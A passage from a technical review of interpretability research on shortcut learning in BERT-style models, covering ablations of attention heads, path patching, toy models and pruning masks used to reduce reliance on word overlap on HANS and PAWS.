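| Ordinary data, with a penalty for correct answers on bias-conflicting examples | 0 |

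The mask trained on ordinary data is the closest match to the method used on BERT, and it did not find a subnetwork that generalizes perfectly, even though one existed. A similar subnetwork might exist in BERT, but it would not necessarily be separate from the heuristic core, because coexisting subnetworks can share heads. Training a mask on bias-conflicting examples may also create a new behavior rather than find an existing one, although the same procedure failed on randomly initialized networks.

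Ahuja and colleagues also found that the pure shortcut subnetwork depended on ambiguous training data. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the correct rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find the subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. MNLI falls between these two cases because it contains counterexamples to the overlap rule, but very few.

Two strategies can also compete while sharing components. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input shows two labeled characters and then an unlabeled one from the same class as one of the first two. The model can find the matching character and copy its label, or it can recall the correct label from training and copy that label from the input.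 It relied mainly on matching at first and mainly on memory later, so the strategies competed. But both used the same second-layer heads to copy the label, and only the first layer changed its role. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before. Ablating the shared heads would presumably have disabled both strategies.

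A narrow behaviour can also depend on a general one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with false answers for 5% of the training questions. The models first learned to give the correct answers even to those questions, and only later memorised the false ones. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the models became substantially less likely to give the memorised answer, even though a memorised answer does not require knowing who Adam's mentor is.

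In both Du's models and BERT, behaviour learned later seems to use components learned earlier. If this pattern is common, the order in which a model learns a shortcut and a better rule is a clue to which one will survive an ablation. The pattern isn't universal, since the network in the grokking study ended up using largely different neurons.

### Ablating the core heads one at a time

Ablating the core heads in the full model is the most direct test of removal. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers and heads counted from 0. The row for other heads averages the results of ablating single heads outside the core.

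| Ablated | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | If-clause | Reported clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Other heads (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
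| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Layer 2, head 5; layer 3, head 7; and layer 4, head 0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

All five core heads in layers 2 to 4 help BERT on all four kinds of bias-conflicting pair. Ablating head 0 in layer 4 cuts accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 45.4% but lowers MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Heads outside the core make almost no difference on average, though a few of them could still matter a great deal.

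Ablating three of the early heads together reduces accuracy on swaps to 3.6%, but MNLI accuracy is still 80.4%. The ablated BERT labels more than 96% of the swaps as entailed, as the overlap shortcut predicts, whereas a model guessing at random would get about two thirds of them right. So the ablation removed much of what had been suppressing the shortcut but left the shortcut itself in place, which means the shortcut can't depend entirely on those three heads.

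Ablating the late heads has a different effect. Ablating head 10 in layer 10 raises accuracy from 33.0% to 41.1% on if-clauses and from 33.4% to 38.7% on reported clauses, but lowers it slightly on the other two kinds of pair. Ablating head 11 in layer 8 raises accuracy on all four kinds. Each kind has 1,000 test pairs, so an accuracy near 33% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 8.1-point gain on if-clauses is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but several of the smaller gains could be.

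These two ablations also lower MNLI accuracy by 1.8 and 2.3 points, more than any other single ablation in the table. Head 9 in layer 9 is an exception. Ablating it leaves MNLI accuracy unchanged and raises the if-clause score by 3.1 points, but it makes little difference to the other pairs.

### Whether the drops are superadditive

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the effects of the three early heads as superadditive, meaning that ablating them together does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. They take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on it. The table supports the description for only some of the tests:

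| Test | Sum of the three single drops (points) | Joint drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Swap | 75.8 | 83.1 |
| Preposition | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| If-clause | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Reported clause | 40.9 | 28.7 |

The drop from joint ablation exceeds the sum of the single drops on both kinds of overlap pair, though only by 2.5 points for prepositions, and is smaller than the sum on both kinds of constituent pair. For reported clauses, it had to be smaller, because the single drops add up to 40.9 points and the largest possible drop was 33.4. The joint drop could have been larger for if-clauses, but 20.1% remains, barely below the 21.2% left after ablating head 0 in layer 4 alone.

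Even clear superadditivity would not prove dependence, because accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above or below zero. If the margin in favor of the right answer is 3 and two heads each independently contribute 2, ablating either head leaves a margin of 1 and the answer stays right, while ablating both leaves −1 and the answer is wrong. Accuracy drops only when both are ablated, even though neither head uses the other's output and no later head uses either. The size of the drops on bias-conflicting pairs is better evidence against removal than their superadditivity.

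### Paraphrases and RoBERTa

The QQP model shows the same split between early and late heads. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on the 8,696 PAWS-QQP pairs that are not paraphrases. The full model got 14.8% of them right, so it had learned much less about word order than the MNLI model. Ablating head 0 in layer 4 reduced this to 3.3%, and ablating head 5 in layer 2 reduced it to 9.9%. Both heads are also in the MNLI core, where ablating them does similar damage.

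Three late heads had the opposite effect. Ablating head 6 in layer 11 gave the largest gain, 2.3 points, to 17.1%, and lowered the QQP score by only 0.1 points. With so many test pairs, the gain is probably real, but it is small, since the model still misclassifies about 83% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases.

The researchers repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT but much more pretraining. It generalizes far better than BERT, scoring 99.4% on swaps and 83.1% on if-clauses. Its subnetworks at 50% sparsity again scored similarly on MNLI, between 84.1% and 85.8%, but very differently on HANS, with scores on swaps ranging from 46.0% to 87.0%. Effective size again rose with generalization, and the 12 subnetworks shared 11 heads that were present before generalization began.

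Single ablations had weaker effects, however. Ablating head 11 in layer 6 caused the largest drop, from 93.2% to 73.9% accuracy on preposition pairs. That is less than half of BERT's largest drop, and accuracy on swaps stayed at 89.8%. The damage was most consistent on reported clauses, where seven of the 11 core heads each lowered accuracy by at least 10 points when ablated.

Ablating some of RoBERTa's core heads raises accuracy on one kind of pair but lowers it on another. Ablating head 1 in layer 5 raises accuracy on reported clauses from 72.6% to 78.9% but lowers it on if-clauses from 83.1% to 75.5%. Ablating head 9 in layer 7 raises accuracy on if-clauses by 4.1 points but lowers it on reported clauses by 10.0. A test with only one of these kinds of pair would show only the gain or only the loss from each ablation. The study's results for GPT-2 are even more mixed.

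### The authors' conclusion and their own table

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that "we cannot make the model more robust by ablating the 'heuristic' components". That conclusion fits the results for the early heads well. In BERT, ablating any of the five core heads in layers 2 to 4 lowers accuracy on all four kinds of bias-conflicting pair, and the ablations that lower it most barely affect MNLI.

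This claim is too strong if it covers all nine heads. The study's definition of the heuristic core includes the late heads as well as the early ones, and ablating some of the late heads makes BERT more accurate on some bias-conflicting pairs. The researchers ablated three early heads together but did not report a joint ablation of the late ones, so the best result from removing core heads is unknown. The gains may also overstate the improvement, because all four test sets contain only non-entailed pairs. A model that answered "entailed" less often would score higher on them without understanding the sentences any better.

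The damage from ablating the early heads also depends on the model and may depend on the fine-tuning run. The single-head results for BERT come from one fine-tuned model per task, and BERT's accuracy on HANS varies widely between fine-tuning runs. If a model already fails on nearly all swaps, ablating the same heads could lower its score on them only slightly. The effect also appears in RoBERTa, where it can be much smaller.

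A later experiment with many more models supports the mixed results in the table. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training strings equally well, one based on whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal and the other on whether the brackets were properly nested. The OOD strings had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested, so a model classified them correctly only if it followed the nesting rule.

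Li and colleagues found two kinds of head that track where the nesting breaks down. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the rule. Sign-matching heads attend more to those positions or to the others, depending on how the string ends. Both kinds were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, so both seemed to help implement it. They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. OOD accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Mean ablation and ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern of results.

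ID accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on average, and changes in ID accuracy correlated weakly with changes in OOD accuracy (0.24). As with BERT's core heads, neither a head's attention pattern nor how much ablating it affected performance on ordinary test data was enough to tell whether removing it would help.

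## Does the robust computation depend on the shortcut component?

Ablating late label heads made GPT-2 less reliant on actors' names, but ablating early word-matching heads made BERT worse on sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. Both results make sense if BERT builds its better features from the word-matching heads' output, while GPT-2 can classify a review without the label heads' output. Two toy models with invented numbers show that this difference alone can determine whether an ablation helps.

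### The same ablation in two toy models

In both models, a positive score means "entailment". Each has an overlap head whose output, o, is 1 if the hypothesis reuses the premise's words and 0 if it shares none of them.

The dependent model also has a role head in a later layer. Its output, m, is 1 if the matching words have swapped roles and 0 otherwise. To compare the roles of "doctor" in the two sentences, this head has to know which words match, and only the overlap head supplies that information. The model computes

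score = 2o − 3m − 1

The pair about the doctor and the president has o = 1 and m = 1, so it scores −2. An entailed pair with the same words in the same roles scores +1. Both scores are correct.

Suppose mean ablation fixes o at 0.8, its average over the dataset. The role head now receives the same input for every pair and can't tell which ones are swapped. Suppose it settles on its own average output, 0.1 (a real head might not). Every pair then scores

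2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 − 1 = +0.3

so the model now gets the swapped pair wrong.

The independent model compares roles without the overlap head's help. Its role signal, r, is +1 if the roles agree and −1 if they don't:

score = 3o + 1.5r − 1

Here the swapped pair scores 3 − 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, which is wrong, because overlap outweighs the role signal. After the same ablation it scores 2.4 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.1, which is correct. The entailed pair drops from +3.5 to +2.9 and stays correct.

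Mean ablation only narrowly corrects the answer for the swapped pair. If o averaged more than about 0.83 over the dataset, that pair would still score above zero. Zero ablation would give the swapped pair −2.5 and the entailed pair +0.5, so both answers would be right. The replacement value can therefore determine whether the ablation works, even when the better feature is fully independent of the shortcut.

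The overlap head has the same output in the two models, so studying that head alone, for instance by looking at what it attends to, could not show whether removing it would help.

### Direct and mediated paths

In the dependent model, the overlap head affects the score along two paths. The direct path is the term 2o, which reaches the output straight through the residual stream. The mediated path runs through the role head, which needs the overlap head's output to compute m. Ablating the overlap head cuts both paths, but an intervention could also cut just one:

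| Pair | No ablation | Both paths cut | Only direct path cut | Only mediated path cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, same roles (entailed) | +1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Same words, swapped roles (not entailed) | −2 | +0.3 | −2.4 | +0.7 |
| No shared words (not entailed) | −1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −1.3 |

Cutting only the direct path preserves the correction, because the role head still receives the word matches. But the model then accepts pairs with no words in common, because overlap was its only evidence against them. Cutting only the mediated path leaves just the overlap shortcut.

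Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to separate such paths in a real network. If components f₀ and f₁ each add their output to the residual stream, the network computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The component f₀ appears twice, once inside f₁ (its mediated path) and once on its own (its direct path). An ordinary ablation changes both. Path patching treats them as separate copies, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

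In the toy model, the effect of making both cuts is the sum of their separate effects. On the swapped pair, cutting the direct path changes the score by −0.4, cutting the mediated path changes it by +2.7, and cutting both changes it by +2.3. Effects in a real transformer often don't sum this way, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their combined input. The usual way to measure a component's effect is to replace its output while the rest of the model runs on the original input. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this measurement combines the effect that travels through the component alone with an interaction with whatever the other components are doing.

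One study ranked attention heads with and without their interactions with other heads, on a task where the model must predict which of two names comes next in a sentence. In GPT-2 medium, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, heads that detect repeated tokens had almost no effect unless certain other heads were active. These heads resemble the word-matchers in BERT, so it is plausible that BERT's word-matchers also work mainly through other heads.

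### What the BERT ablations establish

BERT's behaviour is closest to the last column of the table. Ablating three early heads together removed most of the correction but left the shortcut in place, so other components must still supply the overlap signal or some other evidence that works on ordinary pairs.

BERT's design also makes a mediated effect likely. Its classifier reads the final state of a special token at the start of the input. When a head links one "doctor" to another, it writes its output at the positions of those words, so that output can change the answer only if later heads carry it to the first token. But those later heads might only count the matching words. Bhaskar and colleagues inferred from the ablations that later heads compute better features from the matches, but they did not trace the information from one head to the next.

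The early heads might also just make BERT less likely to answer "entailed". The GPT-2 results in the same study, which include entailed pairs, make this a serious possibility. Ablating head 0 in layer 1 lowered accuracy on if-clauses from 47.4% to 34.5%, but raised accuracy on similar pairs with "since", which are entailed, from 88.8% to 92.4%. Ablating head 5 in layer 5 did the reverse, raising accuracy on if-clauses to 57.6% and lowering it on the "since" pairs to 85.1%. In both cases, at least part of the change looks like a shift in how often the model answers "entailed". The BERT ablations have no matching results for entailed HANS pairs. BERT's steady MNLI accuracy suggests that any such shift was small on ordinary pairs, but it doesn't rule out a large one on pairs with high overlap.

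### What makes a component a shortcut component

Another objection is that the early heads are general word-matchers and shouldn't be called "heuristic". The large overlap between the MNLI and QQP cores fits this view. A shortcut and a better rule in BERT would then share an input, and neither would be built on the other.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. On a broad definition, a shortcut component is any component in a set that is sufficient to produce the shortcut. On a strict definition, the model must also use the component for nothing else. The overlap head meets both definitions in the independent toy model but only the broad one in the dependent model.

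Bhaskar and colleagues' heuristic core nearly meets the broad definition, because even the subnetworks that only apply the shortcut contain it. But the sparsest of these subnetworks also contained all 12 MLP layers and many other heads. They did not report how well the nine core heads perform without those other heads, so it is unknown whether the core is enough to apply the shortcut.

An attention head can appear in the subnetwork, or circuit, for every task because it does something general that many tasks use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks studied, which include addition and Boolean logic. One behaves as an attention sink, meaning that it puts much of its attention on a token that carries little information. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention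 on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in a task about names.

Heads with several jobs also seem common in reasoning tasks. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly read information, such as facts and rules, whereas those in Qwen models make decisions, such as which rule to apply. Purely harmful heads appear to be rare. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores whether each head helps, hinders or makes no difference to a task, and repeats this with different random seeds. Virtually no head hindered the model under every seed on syntax and commonsense tasks, and at most 1.3% did on mathematics. This is only weak evidence about shortcuts, because a shortcut head would look helpful on any test where the shortcut usually works.

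Under the strict definition, the BERT result isn't a counterexample to the case for removal, because the early heads never qualified as shortcut components. But that definition makes the case for removal almost trivially true, since removing a component that does nothing else can hardly damage anything else. It also doesn't help find such components. Someone who picks heads because they attend to repeated words is relying on the broad definition, and the BERT result shows that removing heads picked this way can damage other computations, whether or not the heads count as shortcut components.

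### Damage caused by the ablation itself

BERT's role comparison might also break down only because the average outputs look unfamiliar to later heads.

The study's control was the average effect of ablating single heads outside the core, which was half a point on swapped pairs. This rules out the possibility that losing any head would hurt BERT this much, but not other explanations. The average covers 135 heads in all layers, and many of them may have outputs that hardly vary, so replacing those outputs with their mean would change little. Early heads also feed into more components than late heads do. A fairer control would use heads from the same layers whose ablation changes the residual stream by a similar amount. The joint ablation of three heads should be compared with ablations of random sets of three, which the study doesn't report.

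*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ran controls of this kind on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of words. Huang chose the five heads whose zero ablation did the most damage on half of the examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Four of the five were in the first two layers.

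The chosen heads clearly mattered more than their neighbours. Huang then tested whether they mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task. The evidence for this was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). So matched controls can show that a head is unusually important without showing why.

The evidence from BERT is better in this respect, because the single ablations that most hurt performance on swapped pairs barely affected MNLI, whereas general disruption should affect both. However, MNLI pairs may be easier for a damaged network to get right, since the shortcut alone gives the right answer for many of them.

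Huang also describes a simpler artefact, caused by a coding mistake. A transformer mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before adding them to the residual stream, so zeroing one head's slice of the result after the mixing removes part of every head's output. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with this mistake were almost unrelated to the correct ones (correlation 0.057), and the five most important heads were entirely different. Bhaskar and colleagues' formulas treat each head's contribution separately, which avoids the problem if their code does the same.

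### Simplified models can lose generalization first

The BERT results could also have a more general explanation, which is that simplifying a model tends to damage its OOD performance before its ID performance, whether or not the simplification involves a shortcut. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The models handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly. The researchers then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer's head attends.

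With only four dimensions left, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements, but on new arrangements their predictions often differed and they generalized worse. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features are weakly represented, perhaps because they are rare in training, and that the compression keeps only the strong ones, which may be enough for familiar examples but not for harder ones.

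A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. It was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy earlier text, reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in programming languages absent from the training data.

This account fits the BERT pruning results well, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe those results as a similar gap. The single-head ablations are harder to explain this way. Each removes one of 144 heads, and the typical removal does almost nothing, so general fragility can't explain a 41-point drop from removing one particular head. General fragility also doesn't predict that ablating some late heads would raise accuracy on some bias-conflicting pairs.

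Simplification doesn't always harm generalization. When Friedman and colleagues made the second-layer head put all its attention on its highest-scoring token, the bracket models did slightly better than the originals on nesting deeper than any in training. So how much generalization suffers depends on what the simplification removes, and finding that out for BERT requires tracing information through the model.

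### Tracing the dependence from head to head

Path patching could settle much of this. In the original version, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), all other heads stay fixed at their outputs from the normal run, so one head's change can't travel through them on its way to the chosen receivers. For BERT, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Run BERT on the swapped pairs and store every component's output.
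2. List the heads that might compare roles, for example heads outside the core whose own ablation lowers accuracy on swapped pairs.
3. Ablate head 0 in layer 4, but let the change reach only those heads, and let only their changed output affect the rest of the network.
4. Ablate head 0 in layer 4 normally, but hold the listed heads at their stored outputs.

If the correction depends on word matches passed to the listed heads, step 3 should reproduce most of the drop in accuracy and step 4 should prevent most of it. If neither happens, removing the component lowers accuracy mainly through some other mechanism.

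Either result could still come from heads malfunctioning on unusual input, so researchers could replace the early head's output with its output from a pair in which the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, instead of with the average. That pair has the same overlap as the swapped pair, but both of its sentences assign the same roles. If BERT then classified the swapped pair as entailment, the early head must have been passing on more than the amount of overlap.

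*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) offers a way to score step 4. Its measure, the mediated fraction, is

M = 1 − (damage with the later heads held fixed) / (damage without holding them)

If ablating BERT's head lowered the score on swapped pairs by 41.3 points, but by only 4.1 with the listed heads held fixed, the mediated fraction M would be 0.90. In the astronomy model, M was only 0.03 for four later heads that had looked like good candidates for passing on an early head's effect. That effect might have reached the output through MLP layers, through many small contributions from other heads, or directly.

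A simpler test would hold only the attention weights of later heads fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) calls this pattern-preserving ablation. Later heads attend to the same tokens as before, but the vectors they collect from those tokens can change. If BERT still got the swapped pairs right, the early heads would matter mostly by affecting where later heads attend.

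A plausible account of what attention heads do can be very incomplete when researchers test it path by path. In the standard account, induction heads continue a repeated sequence by using the output of an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model and found that its minimal version explained only 28.2% of the effect on the model's loss. Adding further paths through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

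No published study appears to have run such an experiment on BERT's heuristic core. The closest is *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), which studies a different shortcut in Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters. Laya chooses among options that each have a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description, and it tends to rely on the name. When the researchers moved each name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned Laya followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

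Laya scores each option at a marker token. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in four of the 28 layers. This cut the shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Ablating the 80 most important heads instead cut the shortcut from 75.0% to 29.4% on question types not used to choose the heads, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. Those heads evidently had other functions, and blocking only the marker-to-name connections left most of those functions intact.

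Laya behaves much like the independent toy model. Blocking attention between names and descriptions made little difference, so the markers can use the description without the name. The names still carry information, because the same block on attention to them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5% when the options had no descriptions. The questions were synthetic, and of the twelve predictions that the researchers wrote down beforehand and could score, nine were wrong, including the one about where in the network Laya reads the names.

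Laya's names and descriptions are separate stretches of text, so an edit can block one and leave the other. Word overlap has no separate text to block. In the pair about the doctor and the president, the same links between matching words supply the overlap signal and identify the words whose roles BERT has to compare. Blocking attention between those words would probably remove both, so a successful edit would have to act later, after the model has separated the amount of overlap from the comparison of roles.

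## Does a learned pruning mask remove a shortcut or train a new behaviour?

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head contributes, including the word matches that BERT seems to need for comparing roles. A pruning mask over individual weights can remove part of a head's computation and keep the rest. In 2022, two studies used such masks to make BERT more accurate on HANS without changing any of the remaining weights. In one of them, some masked models got nearly every HANS pair right.

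This improvement seems to contradict Bhaskar and colleagues, who found that BERT generalized worse the more they pruned it. But researchers train these masks on hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, so the improvement could come mostly from that training rather than from removing a shortcut.

### Debiasing with frozen weights

Meissner and colleagues froze the weights of a BERT-base model already fine-tuned on MNLI, trained a score for each weight over 12 epochs, and deleted the low-scoring weights. They trained the scores with a debiasing loss, which gives less importance to examples that a shortcut can solve. Training the scores only for accuracy on MNLI might have preserved the shortcut, which gives the right answer on most high-overlap pairs.

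Finding those examples takes a bias model, a second model that is deliberately weak. An example counts as easy if the bias model answers it correctly and confidently. Meissner and colleagues tried a BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs and BERT-Tiny, which has two layers. They assumed that a model with so little data or capacity can learn only simple rules, so nobody has to name the shortcut in advance.

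Their debiasing loss was the focal loss. In its usual form for debiasing, the loss on one example is

loss = −(1 − β)ᵞ · log p

where p is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label, β is the probability that the bias model gives to it, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 1 and the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 whenever the words match. An ordinary entailed pair then has a weight of 0.05. For the pair about the doctor and the president, β is at most 0.05, so the weight is at least 0.95, or 19 times as much.

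The table gives the results in percent, averaged over five seeds. The PAWS column covers only the non-paraphrases. The bias model trained on few examples did not produce usable results on QQP.

| Version of BERT | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no mask | 84.38 | 61.97 | 92.07 | 23.37 |
| Mask, no debiasing loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 90.91 | 16.38 |
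| Mask, debiasing loss, few-example bias model | 81.85 | 68.69 | – | – |
| Mask, debiasing loss, BERT-Tiny bias model | 82.24 | 67.86 | 89.61 | 28.56 |
| All weights retrained, few-example bias model | 81.02 | 67.06 | – | – |
| All weights retrained, BERT-Tiny bias model | 83.03 | 67.75 | 88.79 | 27.16 |

Pruning without the debiasing loss accounted for about 2 of the 7 points that the best mask gained on HANS, and it increased the model's reliance on word overlap on PAWS. So most of the benefit comes from the loss. Retraining all the weights with the same loss gives similar results, which suggests that training a mask is another form of debiasing training.

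The gains are also modest. Half the pairs in HANS are entailed, and if BERT still got almost all of those right, its accuracy on the other half rose from about 24% to about 37%. On PAWS, accuracy on non-paraphrases rose by 5 points, but the overall score barely changed (44.28 without the mask, 44.34 with it). The mask probably made BERT less likely to answer "paraphrase" in general, in which case it would have lost about as many correct answers on paraphrases as it gained on non-paraphrases.

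What the mask corrects depends on the bias model. Meissner and colleagues also used a bias model that receives only the hypothesis, so it can use words like "not" but can't compare the two sentences. The resulting mask slightly raised accuracy on entailed pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, from 78.47% to 79.03%, whereas the best mask for HANS lowered it to 75.58%. But the mask trained with the hypothesis-only model scored only 64.26% on HANS, about the same as pruning with no debiasing loss.

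### A bias model made of overlap rules

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, trained masks over the 84 million weights in BERT-base's layers. Each weight has a real number m̂ attached to it, and the network keeps the weight only if m̂ reaches a threshold φ:

m = 1 if m̂ ≥ φ, otherwise 0

A small change in m̂ usually doesn't change m, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to m and applies it to m̂ as if the threshold weren't there.

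Their bias model for MNLI was a linear classifier on five hand-written features. Two of the features record whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. These are the lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics that HANS tests, so this bias model, unlike a weak network, has the shortcut written into it.

They combined the two models with a product of experts. During training, the main model's probability for each label is multiplied by the bias model's, and the products are rescaled to sum to 1:

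q(y) = p(y) · b(y) / Σ p(k) · b(k)

loss = −log q(correct label)

Suppose there are only two labels and the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on every high-overlap pair. If the main model gives each label 0.5, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.9 on an entailed pair, for a loss of about 0.1. On the doctor and president pair, which is not entailed, it is 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. To raise the combined probability to 0.5 on that pair, the main model has to give "not entailed" a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes the main model to fit the pairs that the overlap rule gets wrong. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

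With this loss, masks at up to 70% sparsity kept at least 95% of the full model's MNLI accuracy and did clearly better on HANS. They did about as well as masks over a BERT that had been debiased during fine-tuning. In RoBERTa-base, a mask at 50% sparsity raised HANS accuracy from 68.3% to 75.2% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.7 points. Retraining all of RoBERTa's weights with the same loss gave 76.2% on HANS. BERT-large's HANS accuracy was almost the same, at 75.4% with the mask and 76.3% with retraining.

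### Near-perfect scores with HANS in the training data

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how robust a subnetwork of BERT could be. They trained masks over fine-tuned BERT with the ordinary loss, but added HANS's own 30,000 training pairs to the 392,702 pairs in MNLI. At 20 to 70% sparsity, the resulting subnetworks scored nearly 100% on HANS, with MNLI accuracy close to the full model's. They conclude that BERT contains subnetworks that are "almost unbiased".

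The test pairs were new, but the training and test pairs in HANS come from the same templates. The mask had therefore been trained on about 1,000 labeled examples of each construction in the test, so HANS was no longer out-of-distribution for it. McCoy and colleagues had already shown that ordinary fine-tuning on HANS-like pairs produces a large improvement, and researchers don't usually take that improvement as evidence that the original model contained an unbiased model.

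Liu and colleagues then trained masks over a BERT that had never been fine-tuned. It had no trained entailment classifier, so it had no overlap shortcut for entailment that a mask could remove. These masks also scored very high on HANS, though lower on MNLI than masks over fine-tuned BERT. Even without any HANS pairs, masks below 50% sparsity made this BERT about as accurate as a fully fine-tuned one on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so choosing which weights to delete was enough to teach it the task.

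In a third variant, they took a mask found with the help of HANS pairs, reset the remaining weights to their values before fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned them normally, apparently on MNLI alone. At 50% sparsity, the model still scored nearly 90% on HANS. Because the weights had been reset, only the mask could have carried over information from the HANS pairs.

### How much a mask can store

A mask over 84 million weights consists of 84 million yes-or-no choices, which take up to 10.5 megabytes to store. The labels of all 422,702 training pairs in the HANS experiment would fit in less than a tenth of a megabyte. A mask over BERT's 156 heads and MLP layers fits in 20 bytes. These figures are only upper limits, and the scores on new pairs show that the large masks did more than memorise labels. But a large mask can still hold a lot of information from the training data.

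Deleting individual weights can also change what a neuron computes. If a neuron outputs 2a − b, where a and b are two of its inputs, deleting the weight on b leaves 2a, and deleting the weight on a leaves −b. Ablating the whole neuron could only replace its output with a constant. Across millions of weights, such edits can combine into functions that no component of the original model computed.

Those who think the mask removes a shortcut can reply that the weights never changed, so the mask must be using something that was already there. Liu and colleagues take this view, and write that robust subnetworks "already exist in the pre-trained BERT". Pretraining probably supplied much of what the mask uses, since BERT can tell subjects from objects before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped too. Mask training was slower and reached a lower accuracy when it started from the model before fine-tuning,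 especially on HANS. Starting about 55% of the way through fine-tuning worked nearly as well as starting from the fully fine-tuned model. If masks could create any behaviour from any weights, the starting point should matter less. Ahuja and colleagues similarly failed to find generalizing subnetworks in randomly initialized networks.

The two sides mean different things by "exist". Liu and colleagues have shown that some subset of BERT's weights solves the HANS templates. The case for removal depends on the stronger claim that the full model already computes the better feature in its normal operation, but the shortcut outweighs it. The results with never-fine-tuned BERT show that a mask can succeed even when this claim is false.

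Researchers could help separate these two explanations with a control experiment that trains a mask over the same frozen BERT to follow an arbitrary rule, such as answering "entailment" when the hypothesis has an even number of words. If the search learned that rule as easily as it learned HANS, its success on HANS would be weak evidence of what BERT had been computing before pruning.

### Masks over whole neurons

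The objection is weaker when a mask has few entries. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud et al., 2026) introduced BISE, a method that keeps or deletes whole neurons or, in image models, whole filters. One test used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. The color matched the digit in 99% of the training images but carried no information in the test images. An ordinary network classified 88.9% of the test images correctly. Deleting some of its 240 filters, without changing any weights, raised this to 96.1%. The mask fits in 30 bytes, so it can't contain much of a new digit classifier.

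BISE does need a bias label for every training example, in this case the background color. With C classes and a share ρ of training images whose color matches the digit, the loss gives each image a weight:

matching color: 1 / (C · ρ)

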